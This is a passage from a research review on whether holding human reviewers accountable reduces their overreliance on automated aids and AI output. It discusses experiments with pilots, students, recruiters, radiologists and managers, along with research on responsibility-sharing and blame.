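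Feeling accountable may still make pilots check, a sensible hypothesis that fits what the experiments on judgement found. But if an instruction makes pilots feel accountable, and feeling accountable makes them check, the instruction should have increased checking. Either the instruction barely changed how accountable the pilots felt, or the feeling has less influence on behaviour than the correlation suggests, or the experiment was too small to detect an effect.

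Choosing between these would require a good way to measure how accountable people felt, and Wilkins could not find one in the literature. He wrote his own question, which asked students who had just finished a computer task to rate, on a seven-point scale, how prepared they were to justify their decisions to an interviewer. Students who had been expecting an interview averaged 5.55, and those who believed the computer was not recording their data averaged 5.95. The difference was not significant. The question probably measured confidence as much as accountability, because someone who expects difficult questions has more reason to feel unprepared for them.

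### Why students and pilots might differ

The results do not establish that accountability works on students but not on professionals. The effect was significant in the experiment with students and not in the one with professionals, but the second experiment may have been less able to detect the same effect.

Sample size could easily be the reason. Skitka's student experiments for NASA each had between 69 and 144 participants, and airline pilots are much harder to recruit. Suppose a study has 12 pilots who are held accountable and 12 who are not, and accountability halves the number who miss a failure, from six to three. That improvement would be very valuable in a real cockpit. But even if accountability had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 40% of the time, so the result would not be statistically significant. With 100 people in each group, the same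 halving would be clearly significant.

The number of opportunities for error also matters. The aid failed 12 times in the experiment on aided and unaided students, but a realistic flight cannot include nearly that many failures without making pilots suspicious. With only a few failures per pilot, luck affects each pilot's score more, and a real difference between groups is harder to detect.

The other main explanation is that pilots were already accountable. They answer to their airline, to regulators and to the other people on board, and they know that investigators will examine the records after an accident. A student at a desktop simulator answers to nobody until an experimenter holds them accountable, so the same instruction would change much more for the student than for the pilot. Pilots in the comparison group were also flying for researchers who were obviously interested in their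 performance, so it is doubtful that any of them felt unaccountable.

This explanation is plausible, and people sometimes use it to defend accountability. But if the pilots were already about as accountable as an instruction could make them, then every one of them shut down a working engine despite being that accountable. An employer whose reviewers already answer for their decisions could then expect little from reminding them of it. If the sample was merely too small to detect an effect, reminders might still do some good. The pilot study does not show which explanation is correct.

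The tasks also differed. Pilots have to weigh a fire warning against instruments that can fail, unlike the students' gauges, and delay could be disastrous if the fire is real. Accountability might therefore have made some pilots more likely to act on the warning, since shutting down an engine after a fire alarm is easier to defend than leaving it running.

Wilkins later found only two published experiments on accountability in people working with automation, the student experiment of 2000 and one from 2017. Both had favourable results, but his count omits the pilot study.

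Wilkins points out two limits on applying the favourable experiments to ordinary jobs. A researcher acting as an authority figure was present during the sessions, but most reviewers spend little of their day with a supervisor beside them. The sessions also seem to have been short, whereas the professional pilots had been accountable for years, and Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effect of making someone accountable lasts.

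## Later experiments with automated aids and AI

Since the flight simulations, few researchers have tested whether accountability changes how people use automated aids, and their results conflict. Students in a combat simulation coped better with a poor aid when they were accountable. Students choosing among job applicants did not check a dashboard significantly more after reading that they were responsible for the choice. Radiologists followed some wrong AI results slightly more often when they believed the results would stay on file.

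### A combat task and a simulated hospital

The favourable 2017 experiment that Wilkins counted was a visual search task. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 undergraduates identify targets in simulated combat with advice from an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the 60% aid made more identification errors than those with the 80% aid, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

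Accountability could have closed the gap between the two aids in either of two ways. Accountable students may have made fewer errors with the 60% aid, as Shah and Bliss conclude, presumably because they relied on it less and looked for themselves. That would be the selective checking an employer wants. Or they may have made more errors with the 80% aid, for instance by overriding correct advice. The groups were also small, with about 13 students for each combination of reliability and accountability. And an aid that is wrong on two cases in five gives its users many more reasons to doubt it than a reviewer has with a system that fails once a week.

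To test whether accountability works without an authority figure in the room, Wilkins posed as an assistant who knew little about the study. Each of the 40 students ran a simulated hospital for 16 minutes while a computer agent ran another. A hospital earned a point for every patient treated, and students could lend the agent their doctors, nurses and surgeons. Half of the students read in their training slides that an expert would interview them afterwards "to justify your strategies". The other half were told that a hard-drive fault was preventing the computer from recording anything, and an unplugged drive lay beside it as proof.

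Accountable students lent staff 13.9 times on average and the others 9.25 times. The agent therefore treated more patients when its partner was accountable (57.95 against 53.2), while the accountable students treated fewer themselves (79.6 against 82.6). The combined scores, 137.55 and 135.8, did not differ significantly. In the journal version, *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) add that accountable students took longer to decide but did not report a heavier workload.

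This experiment provides little evidence about automation bias because the agent gave no advice, so the students had no wrong output to catch. It shows that the prospect of an interview can change behaviour without a supervisor nearby. Wilkins sees the lending as a sign that the students engaged with the whole system, but they could equally have been preparing for the interview, since lending is easier to defend than hoarding surgeons. The comparison group also believed that nobody would see what they did, so a new accountability rule at work would probably make a smaller difference.

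### The applicant dashboard

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) is the most informative of the later experiments because it recorded which evidence people opened as well as what they decided. Its 93 participants, mostly psychology students, imagined they were recruiters. They picked five of ten applicants to head a marketing department and then five of ten to manage a psychosocial facility, with at most ten minutes for each task.

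A dashboard rated the applicants' suitability. In each task it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". The opening screen showed only the ratings and a few keywords. Clicking on an applicant opened a profile, which linked to detail pages on education, abilities and personality, and to a transcript of the applicant answering a chatbot's personality questions. The planted errors were visible only in the profiles and their detail pages, so participants who decided from the opening screen had not checked the ratings.

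Kupfer and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three written instructions. The control group read only how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that artificial intelligence had produced the ratings, that "errors might occur", and that it was essential to check "all relevant information" before deciding. The third group read about Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. They also read "you are obligated to verify the dashboard's assessment" and "You are responsible for the selection decision", and learned that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

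The averages for the three groups were as follows. The times are sums of the published averages for profiles, detail pages and transcripts.

| | Control (28 people) | Warned of errors (33) | Told they were responsible (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages visited, task 1 | 8.32 | 15.18 | 10.47 |
| Detail pages visited, task 2 | 8.43 | 14.76 | 9.91 |
| Transcript pages visited, task 1 | 1.43 | 2.76 | 1.66 |
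| Transcript pages visited, task 2 | 1.21 | 2.33 | 1.75 |
| Seconds beyond the opening screen, task 1 | 310 | 231 | 286 |
| Seconds beyond the opening screen, task 2 | 344 | 337 | 334 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), task 1 | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), task 2 | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warned group visited significantly more detail pages than the control group in the first task. In the second task, it visited significantly more transcript pages and spent longer on them. The responsible group did not differ significantly from the control group on any measure of checking. Neither instruction significantly changed how many suitable applicants people chose.

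The responsible group made no more effort, but it may have felt more answerable, in which case the sequence from demand to checking broke between the second step and the third. It scored 3.50 out of 5 on a question about feeling responsible, against 2.64 for the control group and 2.70 for the warned group. However, the question asked whether participants had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the GDPR. Only the responsible group had just read about the GDPR, so the others had little reason to agree, however responsible they felt. Agreeing also meant claiming to have checked. The responsible group made that claim more readily than the control group, although the two groups' recorded behaviour was much the same, so its answers may show only that it remembered the instruction.

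The experiment was also too small to show that the responsibility instruction had no effect. In the first task, the 95% confidence interval for its effect ran from about four fewer detail pages than the control group to about eight more, which would have nearly doubled the checking. Kupfer and colleagues calculated in advance that 90 participants would be enough to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, but a comparison between two groups of about 30 would detect a true difference of that size only about one time in three. To detect it 80% of the time, they would have needed about 100 people in each group.

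For the same reason, the experiment does not establish that warnings work better than responsibility. Kupfer and colleagues compared the warned and responsible groups with the control group, but not with each other. The warning had its clearest effect on detail pages in the first task. A rough calculation from their figures for those pages suggests that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the two groups about 8% of the time, so that gap isn't significant by the usual 5% standard either.

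The warned group's checking also looks less impressive in the bottom half of the table. They visited more pages than the control group but spent no more time beyond the opening screen, and in the first task they spent 79 seconds less. Some of them may have known what they were looking for, or they may have been clicking through. In the second task, all their significant gains were in the transcripts, which revealed none of the planted errors. They still rated their own decisions higher than the control group did, at 4.26 against 3.72 out of 5.

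Across all participants, those who were more active on profiles and detail pages tended to choose more suitable applicants, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49. The task left little room for improvement, though, since every group averaged more than four out of five. Kupfer and colleagues also excluded four people whose response times were far below average in both tasks, who may have been the most inclined to accept the dashboard's ratings without checking them.

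The participants' circumstances could also have weakened the instruction's effect. The students lost nothing if they picked the wrong marketing director, and they would never meet the applicants. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that students in a laboratory expect to be evaluated anyway, which would leave the control group feeling more responsible than intended. They say that Skitka and colleagues had the same difficulty. Experienced recruiters might also behave differently, since they tend to be more confident in their own judgement and rely less on a system.

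Kupfer and colleagues also offer the advantage of process accountability over outcome accountability as an explanation. This does not fit their own instruction very well, because participants were told to expect questions about their reasoning. The legal wording seems a more likely explanation. Article 22 protects applicants, and quoting it gives a recruiter no idea what might be wrong with the ratings or where to look. Both groups were told to verify, but only the warning gave people a reason to expect a mistake. The responsible group also wasn't told who would ask about their reasoning, or whether that person would know anything about recruitment. A similarly impersonal written notice had made no difference to Schillemans's regulators.

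Many employers would nevertheless write a very similar notice, because one that cites the law, states that the human decides and mentions a possible review is inexpensive and satisfies the legal department. Kupfer and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that such notices reduce automation bias, and a weaker reason to doubt that accountability in general does.

### Justifying an estimate and leaving a record

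In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, responsibility had no clear effect. Two other experiments from 2023 suggest that pressure to justify a decision may sometimes make people follow a machine more.

In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023), 410 paid online workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk imagined owning a house and estimated its value. Some needed the figure to decide whether to sell, an operating decision. Others had to report it on a business loan application that a loan officer would examine. After giving a first estimate, participants saw advice from either an algorithm or an estate agent and then gave a final figure. Some also learned that 90% of the adviser's estimates were accurate.

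The loan application created only slightly more pressure. Participants applying for a loan rated their concern about justifying their use of the advice at 3.82 out of 7, against 3.44 for those deciding whether to sell. The main outcome was the weight of advice, which measures how far people move from their first estimate towards the adviser's, from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely).

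| Weight given to the algorithm's advice | Deciding whether to sell | Reporting to a lender |
|---|---|---|
| No accuracy rate given | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 90% accuracy rate given | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The advice was always 6% below the participant's own first estimate, so someone who began at $300,000 saw advice of $282,000. When participants saw no accuracy rate, the average weight they gave the advice would take a seller to about $290,500 and a loan applicant to about $287,000. Aghazadeh and colleagues had not formally predicted this difference. They attribute it to a belief that algorithms are objective, which is useful to someone who has to defend a number. In a supplementary experiment, participants told to aim for objectivity preferred the algorithm over the human more strongly than those told to aim for accuracy.

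The experiment cannot show whether the loan applicants' greater reliance on the algorithm led to more errors, because the advice depended on each participant's own guess and so wasn't right or wrong. Accountability is also not the only difference between selling and borrowing. A borrower may worry about overstating the value of a house on a legal document and see the algorithm's lower figure as a safer choice.

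In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the others, they saw results that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI program's, including eight false alarms and four missed cancers. In one session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would be kept, and in another, that the results would be deleted.

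On the eight images where the AI raised a false alarm, the radiologists wrongly asked for a follow-up 51.4% of the time without AI, 80.5% when they thought its results would be deleted and 86.0% when they thought the results would be kept. The difference between the last two rates was statistically significant. On the four cancers that the AI missed, the radiologists' miss rate was 2.7% without AI, 26.7% when they thought the results would be deleted and 33.0% when they thought the results would be kept, though the difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues suspect that radiologists are reluctant to contradict an AI system when there is a record of the disagreement.

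The effect of the record is small compared with the effect of the wrong AI result, and it is based on very few decisions. The analysis included only five radiologists, after the researchers excluded a sixth who doubted the cover story. Each read eight images, making 40 decisions in total, so the gap between 80.5% and 86.0% amounts to about two decisions. The radiologists also believed in every session that colleagues would evaluate their performance. The sessions differed in whether anyone could later compare the radiologists' decisions with the AI's. If anything, making that comparison possible seems to have made them more compliant with the AI.

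### Experiments from 2026

The latest experiments on people reviewing AI output have mostly varied factors other than accountability. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, for example, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts deliberately wrong marks for student work and varied whether the marks were attributed to a human or an AI.

The experiment that comes closest to testing accountability also tests labels. In the preliminary paper *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance and invited them to review five documents with built-in errors. Managers in the same field saw the same documents, but each was told that they came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference.

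Managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts, 23% of those surveyed, did respond differently when the author was an AI employee instead of an AI tool. They assigned about nine percentage points less of the accountability to themselves and eight points more to the AI. The share of errors they caught fell by seven points, which implies a drop from about 44% to 37%. They were also 22 points more likely to ask for someone else to review the documents.

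Feeling less accountable coincided with catching fewer errors, as the theory predicts. However, the researchers randomly assigned the label, not the feeling, so the label could have reduced checking in another way, perhaps by making the work seem more finished. The result also comes from a subgroup of fewer than 300 people divided among three labels. Organisations with AI on their charts differ from others in size, industry and enthusiasm for AI, and these differences, rather than the chart, may explain why their managers responded to the label.

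A trial now under way should give more direct evidence. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026) is a registration for two online experiments of about 400 people each. The researchers plan to have participants forecast product demand, in most cases with advice from an AI tool. In the first experiment, either the participant or a separate analytics team is accountable for the tool's errors. The second splits accountability into three parts: who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. Groups of about 80 people will give the researchers a better chance of detecting a moderate effect than Kupfer and colleagues had. They will measure forecasting errors as well as the weight of advice, so they can tell whether people rely on the tool more wisely or only less.

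The trial has no results yet and is due to run until December 2027. It was registered on 30 March 2026, more than two months after the listed start of the intervention, which slightly weakens the protection that registering a plan in advance is meant to provide. In the conference abstract *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe another relevant experiment but report no results. They randomly made some participants accountable before a decision, to see whether this would stop them from following an algorithm mainly when it confirmed their stereotypes.

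### Whether participants with nothing at stake exaggerate the bias

Online participants earn more by finishing quickly, and a wrong answer usually costs them nothing. If that is why they accept bad advice, experiments on them may overstate automation bias among people doing their own jobs.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, make a good case for this. They count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge matters they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Three other studies used experts on realistic tasks and did find bias, but it was much weaker. (The groups they describe add up to ten studies with automation bias, so the count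 is approximate.) *AI Knows Best?*, a 2025 paper on decisions in tutoring, found a similar difference within a single experiment, where people recruited online made mistakes with the AI significantly more often than tutors did.

These comparisons cannot separate the effect of motivation from that of knowledge. A tutor may care more about a tutoring decision than an online worker does, but the tutor also knows more about tutoring and is better able to recognise bad advice.

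Beck and colleagues did vary motivation on its own, through the accuracy bonus, but it had no consistent effect. The effort needed to disagree with the AI mattered more. Participants who had to type in the right value whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values. This fits the idea that people try to save effort, but suggests that a reward doesn't necessarily stop them. A much larger bonus might have worked. Attitude was the best predictor of performance, with participants who were sceptical of AI catching errors more reliably than those who favoured automation.

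Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists are harder to dismiss as unmotivated, because reading X-rays is their job and they believed that colleagues would compare their results. They still missed roughly ten times as many of the four cancers when the AI called the images normal. They knew that no patient was at risk, so they could perform better in a clinic. Low motivation seems to inflate automation bias in many online experiments, but the bias does not seem to disappear among professionals.

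The objection is weaker against the direct tests of accountability, most of which brought students or professionals into a laboratory or simulator. Those tests could also err in either direction. People who start out careless have more room to improve when held accountable, so the tests could overstate the benefit of accountability. But a request for reasons from an anonymous researcher carries little weight with people who will never meet that researcher, so the tests could also understate it.

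### The direct tests compared

Seven experiments with reported results have varied how accountable people were while they used an automated system. Aghazadeh et al. and Bernstein et al. did so indirectly, by changing the purpose of the decision or the record of the machine's output. The two experiments that found fewer errors both used students as participants.

| Experiment | What the experimenters changed | Sample | Effect on checking | Effect on errors |
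|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier and colleagues, 1998 | Made some pilots accountable | Professional pilots | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Skitka and colleagues, 2000 | Made students answer for different aspects of a flight task | Students | More checking, according to Kupfer and colleagues | Fewer omission and commission errors when students answered for accuracy or overall performance |
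| Shah and Bliss, 2017 | Made some students accountable, with a 60% or 80% reliable aid | 52 undergraduates | Not reported | Extra errors with the 60% aid disappeared |
| León and colleagues, 2021 | Announced an interview, or said that nothing was being recorded | 40 students | No output to check; slower decisions | No wrong output to catch; lower own score, higher partner score |
| Kupfer and colleagues, 2023 | Cited the GDPR, assigned responsibility and announced questions about reasoning | 93 people, mostly students | No significant effect | No significant effect |
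| Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2023 | Had people report an estimate to a lender instead of using it themselves | 410 online workers | Not measured | Not measurable; more weight on the algorithm when its accuracy was unknown |
| Bernstein and colleagues, 2023 | Said that AI results would be kept or deleted | 5 radiologists | Not reported | More false alarms accepted when results were kept; no significant effect on missed cancers |

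## Whether reviewers feel answerable for a machine's output

Most of these experimenters made people accountable by telling them that they were. Such an instruction may not affect checking, because a reviewer can accept that she answers for her decisions and still feel that someone else is responsible for the machine's part. Reviewers who report feeling answerable may not check the output either. The feeling was associated with checking among the pilots, but not among the students who read the GDPR notice.

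### Sharing a task with a machine or a colleague

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less responsible for a task when others share it. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané proposed the idea in 1968 while studying why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Kupfer and colleagues suggest it as one cause of automation bias, because people may hand part of their responsibility to an automatic system without noticing, as they would to a co-worker.

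Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, tested whether sharing a decision with a computer affects people's sense of responsibility as much as sharing it with a person does. Their 399 participants, mostly students, played a game in which the deciders could split money equally or take slightly more and leave another player with very little. Some decided alone. Others decided jointly with another person, or with a computer that chose each option as often as earlier players had. In joint decisions, the selfish split took effect only if both chose it. Before learning the outcome, the deciders rated their responsibility for it from 0 to 100. Those who shared the decision with a person rated themselves 14 points lower than those who decided alone, and those who shared it with a computer gave about the same ratings as those who shared it with a person.

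The game resembles reviewing a machine's output, where a wrong output takes effect only if the reviewer accepts it. Players who shared the decision could each block the selfish split, yet they felt less responsible than players who decided alone. They also chose the selfish split somewhat more often, but the difference was not significant.

If people feel less responsible when they share a task, adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. Skitka cites an experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and those working in threes made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. She then ran her own test with 144 students, 48 of whom did the flight task alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot tracked the target and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped monitor the displays and worked through multiplication problems. The experimenters told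 both students that they were responsible for monitoring. As before, the aid missed six events and gave six wrong directives.

The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across all crews, the averages were 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. If two students had each missed an average of 1.85 of the six events independently, both would have missed the same event only about 0.6 times on average, so a co-pilot who watched as closely as a lone pilot should have noticeably reduced omission errors. Diffusion of responsibility could explain why this did not happen, but so could the multiplication problems.

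Skitka also varied the training. The experimenters told one group that they could verify the aid's directives, and a second that they must, which is the instruction many employers give. They told a third group to verify every directive too, but also explained what omission and commission errors are, why people make them and how to avoid them. The three groups made 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 commission errors respectively, and only the third did significantly better than the others. None of the training affected omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive on the screen had no effect.

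### How much a reviewer changes the result

A reviewer may also feel less responsible because she actually contributes less to the outcome. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) distinguishes role responsibility, the duties assigned to a person, from causal responsibility, the person's actual influence on the outcome. Causal responsibility depends on how the machine and the reviewer behave, so an employer can't simply assign it.

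For yes-or-no decisions, Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, calculate it as

Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is the person's action and Y is the machine's output. H(X) measures how uncertain an outsider would be about the action, and H(X|Y) how uncertain the outsider would still be after seeing the output. Someone who always follows the machine scores 0, because the output gives the action away. Someone whose actions have no connection with the output scores 1. Suppose a machine flags half of all cases. A reviewer who agrees with it 90% of the time, whether or not it flags the case, scores 0.47. One who agrees 99% of the time scores 0.08.

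Douer and Meyer had 30 pairs of engineering students do a quality-control task. One student in each pair, the user, judged from the height of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective, with help from an alert system. The other sat behind and watched. Each pair worked with two systems, a weaker one that classified 69% of items correctly, about as well as the user could have done alone, and a stronger one that classified 87% correctly. Both students then rated how much the user had contributed.

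| | Stronger system | Weaker system |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of a user who makes the best use of the system | 12% | 69% |
| Responsibility measured from users' actions | 49% | 81% |
| Users' rating of their own responsibility (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Observers' rating of the users' responsibility (1 to 7) | 3.1 | 4.2 |

Users and observers both recognised that the user contributed less with the stronger system, but observers gave the difference less weight. A manager who judges the same way will blame a reviewer too much for accepting a wrong output from a trustworthy system.

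With the stronger system, users contributed far more than they should have. The published rates imply that they were right about 81% of the time, whereas always following the system would have made them right 87% of the time. Pressing people to feel responsible for an accurate machine could therefore make the results worse, at least when they have no better evidence than the machine, as with these students, who had only the rectangle to go on.

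The users who were watched behaved almost exactly like students in an earlier experiment who had used the same two systems without an observer, so being watched made no obvious difference. But the observer was a fellow student, and the users did not have to explain themselves to anyone.

Causal responsibility is an imperfect guide to how answerable a reviewer ought to feel. Someone who carefully checks a machine that is right every time scores 0, even though she would have caught a mistake if there had been one, while ignoring the machine and tossing a coin earns a score of 1. Still, the measure shows why telling reviewers that they are fully responsible may not convince them. A reviewer who almost never changes the result is correct to think that most results would have been the same without her.

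### Choices, explanations and advisers

The design of a system can further weaken reviewers' feeling of being answerable. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a delivery drone through ten short flights. Each flight ran into trouble, and the screen then showed six possible actions. For some participants, an AI system had greyed out two, four or five of these as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from. Everyone could also reject all the actions.

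People who could select only one action made better decisions, because the AI always left the right action available in the first nine flights. They also felt less responsible, less knowledgeable and less like they had caused what happened than the other groups did. How responsible people felt did not differ significantly between those with two, four or six actions.

The single-action group could accept or reject the AI's proposal, as many reviewers can, but rejecting everything did not save the drone, and participants did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and warn that designers might offer such choices to make oversight look genuine. In their own experiment, the last flight ended in a crash whatever the participant did, yet people with two or more options still reported more responsibility afterwards than people with one. A reviewer can therefore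 feel answerable without having had any means of preventing the failure.

Explanations, which designers often add to help reviewers catch mistakes, might also shift responsibility towards the machine. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's advice, and could then change their answer. By design, the AI was right only half the time. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's advice.

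Participants who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Those who found it more transparent held it more responsible for the outcome, and those who held it more responsible more often gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Perceived transparency also had a smaller, direct association with fewer such mistakes. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can encourage overreliance by making people feel that the AI is responsible.

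In this chain, only whether participants saw explanations was randomly assigned. The simple correlations between seeing explanations and holding the AI responsible (0.10), and between seeing explanations and adopting wrong advice (0.11), are small enough to be due to chance. Participants answered the questions about responsibility after the task, so following the AI may have led them to hold it responsible. Matschak and colleagues propose reminding users that the final decision is theirs, but they did not test this remedy.

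People seem less willing to shift blame onto a machine than onto a person. Gazit, Arazy and Hertz (2023), in *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors*, found that participants saw human advisers as more responsible than algorithmic ones, and that this affected which kind they preferred. Making it harder to pass on responsibility changed participants' views of the human advisers' responsibility, but not of the algorithms'.

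In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023) tested the same motive on 143 managers, who received a poor sales forecast from a human or an AI and could adjust it. Managers expected to write a justification if their final forecast was off by more than 10%, but some were told they would be excused if they left the advice unchanged. This excuse reduced the average adjustment from 5.05% to 2.76% when the adviser was human. It did not do so when the adviser was an AI (5.18% without the excuse and 5.99% with it), except perhaps among managers who felt at ease interacting with the AI.

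This evidence is fairly weak. The difference between the human and AI advisers narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers excluded 82 of the original 225 managers, mostly for failing comprehension questions. That left 87 managers without the excuse and only 56 with it, so the remaining groups may have differed in other ways.

Aschauer and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Kirchkamp and Strobel, whose players reported how responsible they felt for a joint outcome. Aschauer and colleagues' managers instead had to consider what their superiors would accept as an excuse. A reviewer may feel less responsible because a machine did much of the work, but still not expect her manager to blame the machine.

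### The moral crumple zone

Reviewers who expect to be blamed may be right. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, even for things they could barely control. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that here the operator is harmed and the technology's reputation is protected.

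One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading the operators relied on wrongly suggested there was plenty, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Another case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon said the Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off.

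The public seems to judge in a similar way. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments with 2,668 people. When a vehicle injured a pedestrian, participants held the occupants of a driverless car more responsible than passengers in an ordinary taxi, although neither could control the vehicle. Elish does not think the person using the machine always gets the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer took the blame, partly because a months-long investigation had traced the fault before the press reported it.

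Elish's argument is about who gets blamed, but even unfair blame could make people careful. She accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way. In a commentary on research with managers, Poznań University of Economics and Business suggests that people may think harder about ethical decisions when they work with an algorithm, because they can't share the blame with it as they could with a colleague.

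Expecting blame can help only if more care would change the outcome. The Uber safety driver was looking down shortly before the crash, so the prospect of blame might have kept her eyes on the road. The operators at Three Mile Island had no gauge showing the water level in the reactor core, and expecting blame would not have given them that information.

### What a reviewer needs in order to feel answerable

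A rule can make a reviewer feel answerable, and justifiably so, only if she has real authority to override the machine. She has a meaningful choice if rejecting an output sends the case to someone who will assess it properly. If rejecting it only holds up the queue until she gives in, her position is much like that of the drone overseers who had only one action available. Authority is also of little use without independent evidence. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, ask what a person can be responsible for when everything she knows about an event comes through the system.

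A reviewer also has to see that her work makes a difference. Douer and Meyer recommend showing users and their managers how well the system performs and how much the human contributes. If the system is accurate, this could backfire by showing the reviewer how rarely she changes a result. It might be better to report the share of the system's errors that she corrects. Suppose a system is right in 980 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewer corrects 12 of the other 20. She has changed about 1% of the results but corrected 60% of the errors. To estimate the 60% figure, her employer would have to audit some of the cases she accepted, because otherwise nobody would know about the eight errors she missed.

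Finally, the reviewer needs to know what someone will ask her. A supervisor can announce a question without revealing a preferred answer, so this is compatible with Tetlock's finding that people think harder when they don't know their audience's views. If she expects to explain which records she compared with the output, and what she would have done if they hadn't matched, she knows what to do before she accepts it, which she wouldn't learn from reading only that she is responsible for the decision.

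## How answerable reviewers protect themselves from blame

A reviewer who expects questions about her decision can prepare by checking the machine's output against other records, or by working out which answer will be easiest to defend, which is often the machine's. The second approach also takes effort, so a reviewer can feel fully answerable, work hard, and still accept at least as many wrong outputs as before.

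### Pleasing the audience and defending earlier decisions

In the political-opinion experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, thinking was most complex among people who didn't know their listener's views and wrote down their thoughts before stating a position. Complexity and attitude were each scored from 1 to 7, with higher attitude scores being more liberal. The averages for all the groups follow.

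| Expected listener | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, position first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People who knew their listener's views shifted their own views towards them, but only if they had written down their thoughts first. This surprised Tetlock and colleagues, who had expected people to conform almost automatically. When they adjusted for the private thoughts people had listed, the shift shrank but did not disappear. So people seem to have partly persuaded themselves of the listener's view, by imagining how that person saw the issue, and partly said what would please the listener.

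People who had already stated a position did not shift their views towards the listener's. Among them, those who expected to justify themselves had simpler thoughts than those who were anonymous, because they mostly listed reasons why they were right. Tetlock and colleagues call this defensive bolstering. Anonymous participants thought in about equally complex ways whether they stated a position first or last, so stating a position first narrowed people's thinking only when they also expected to justify it.

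Suppose a caseworker knows that her manager is proud of a new risk-scoring system. If she reacts as these participants did, she will lean towards its scores, partly because she has thought about the case as her manager would. She may find real reasons to support a wrong score and sincerely believe her written justification. Demanding a more thorough justification would not help much, since she would look for more reasons of the same kind. If she knew that her manager distrusted the system, she would lean towards overriding it instead.

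Objecting gets harder once she has approved similar outputs. Suppose the system has been ignoring one type of income, and she accepts thirty of the affected scores before she notices something odd about the thirty-first. If she objects now, someone may ask why she accepted the first thirty. Tetlock and colleagues cite an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

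The opinion experiment applies only loosely to a caseworker. The participants defended views they had stated minutes earlier on the same issue, whereas a caseworker's approval of thirty old cases commits her only indirectly on the next one. The differences in complexity were also small, and no group's average reached 3, the score for someone who clearly sees two sides of a question.

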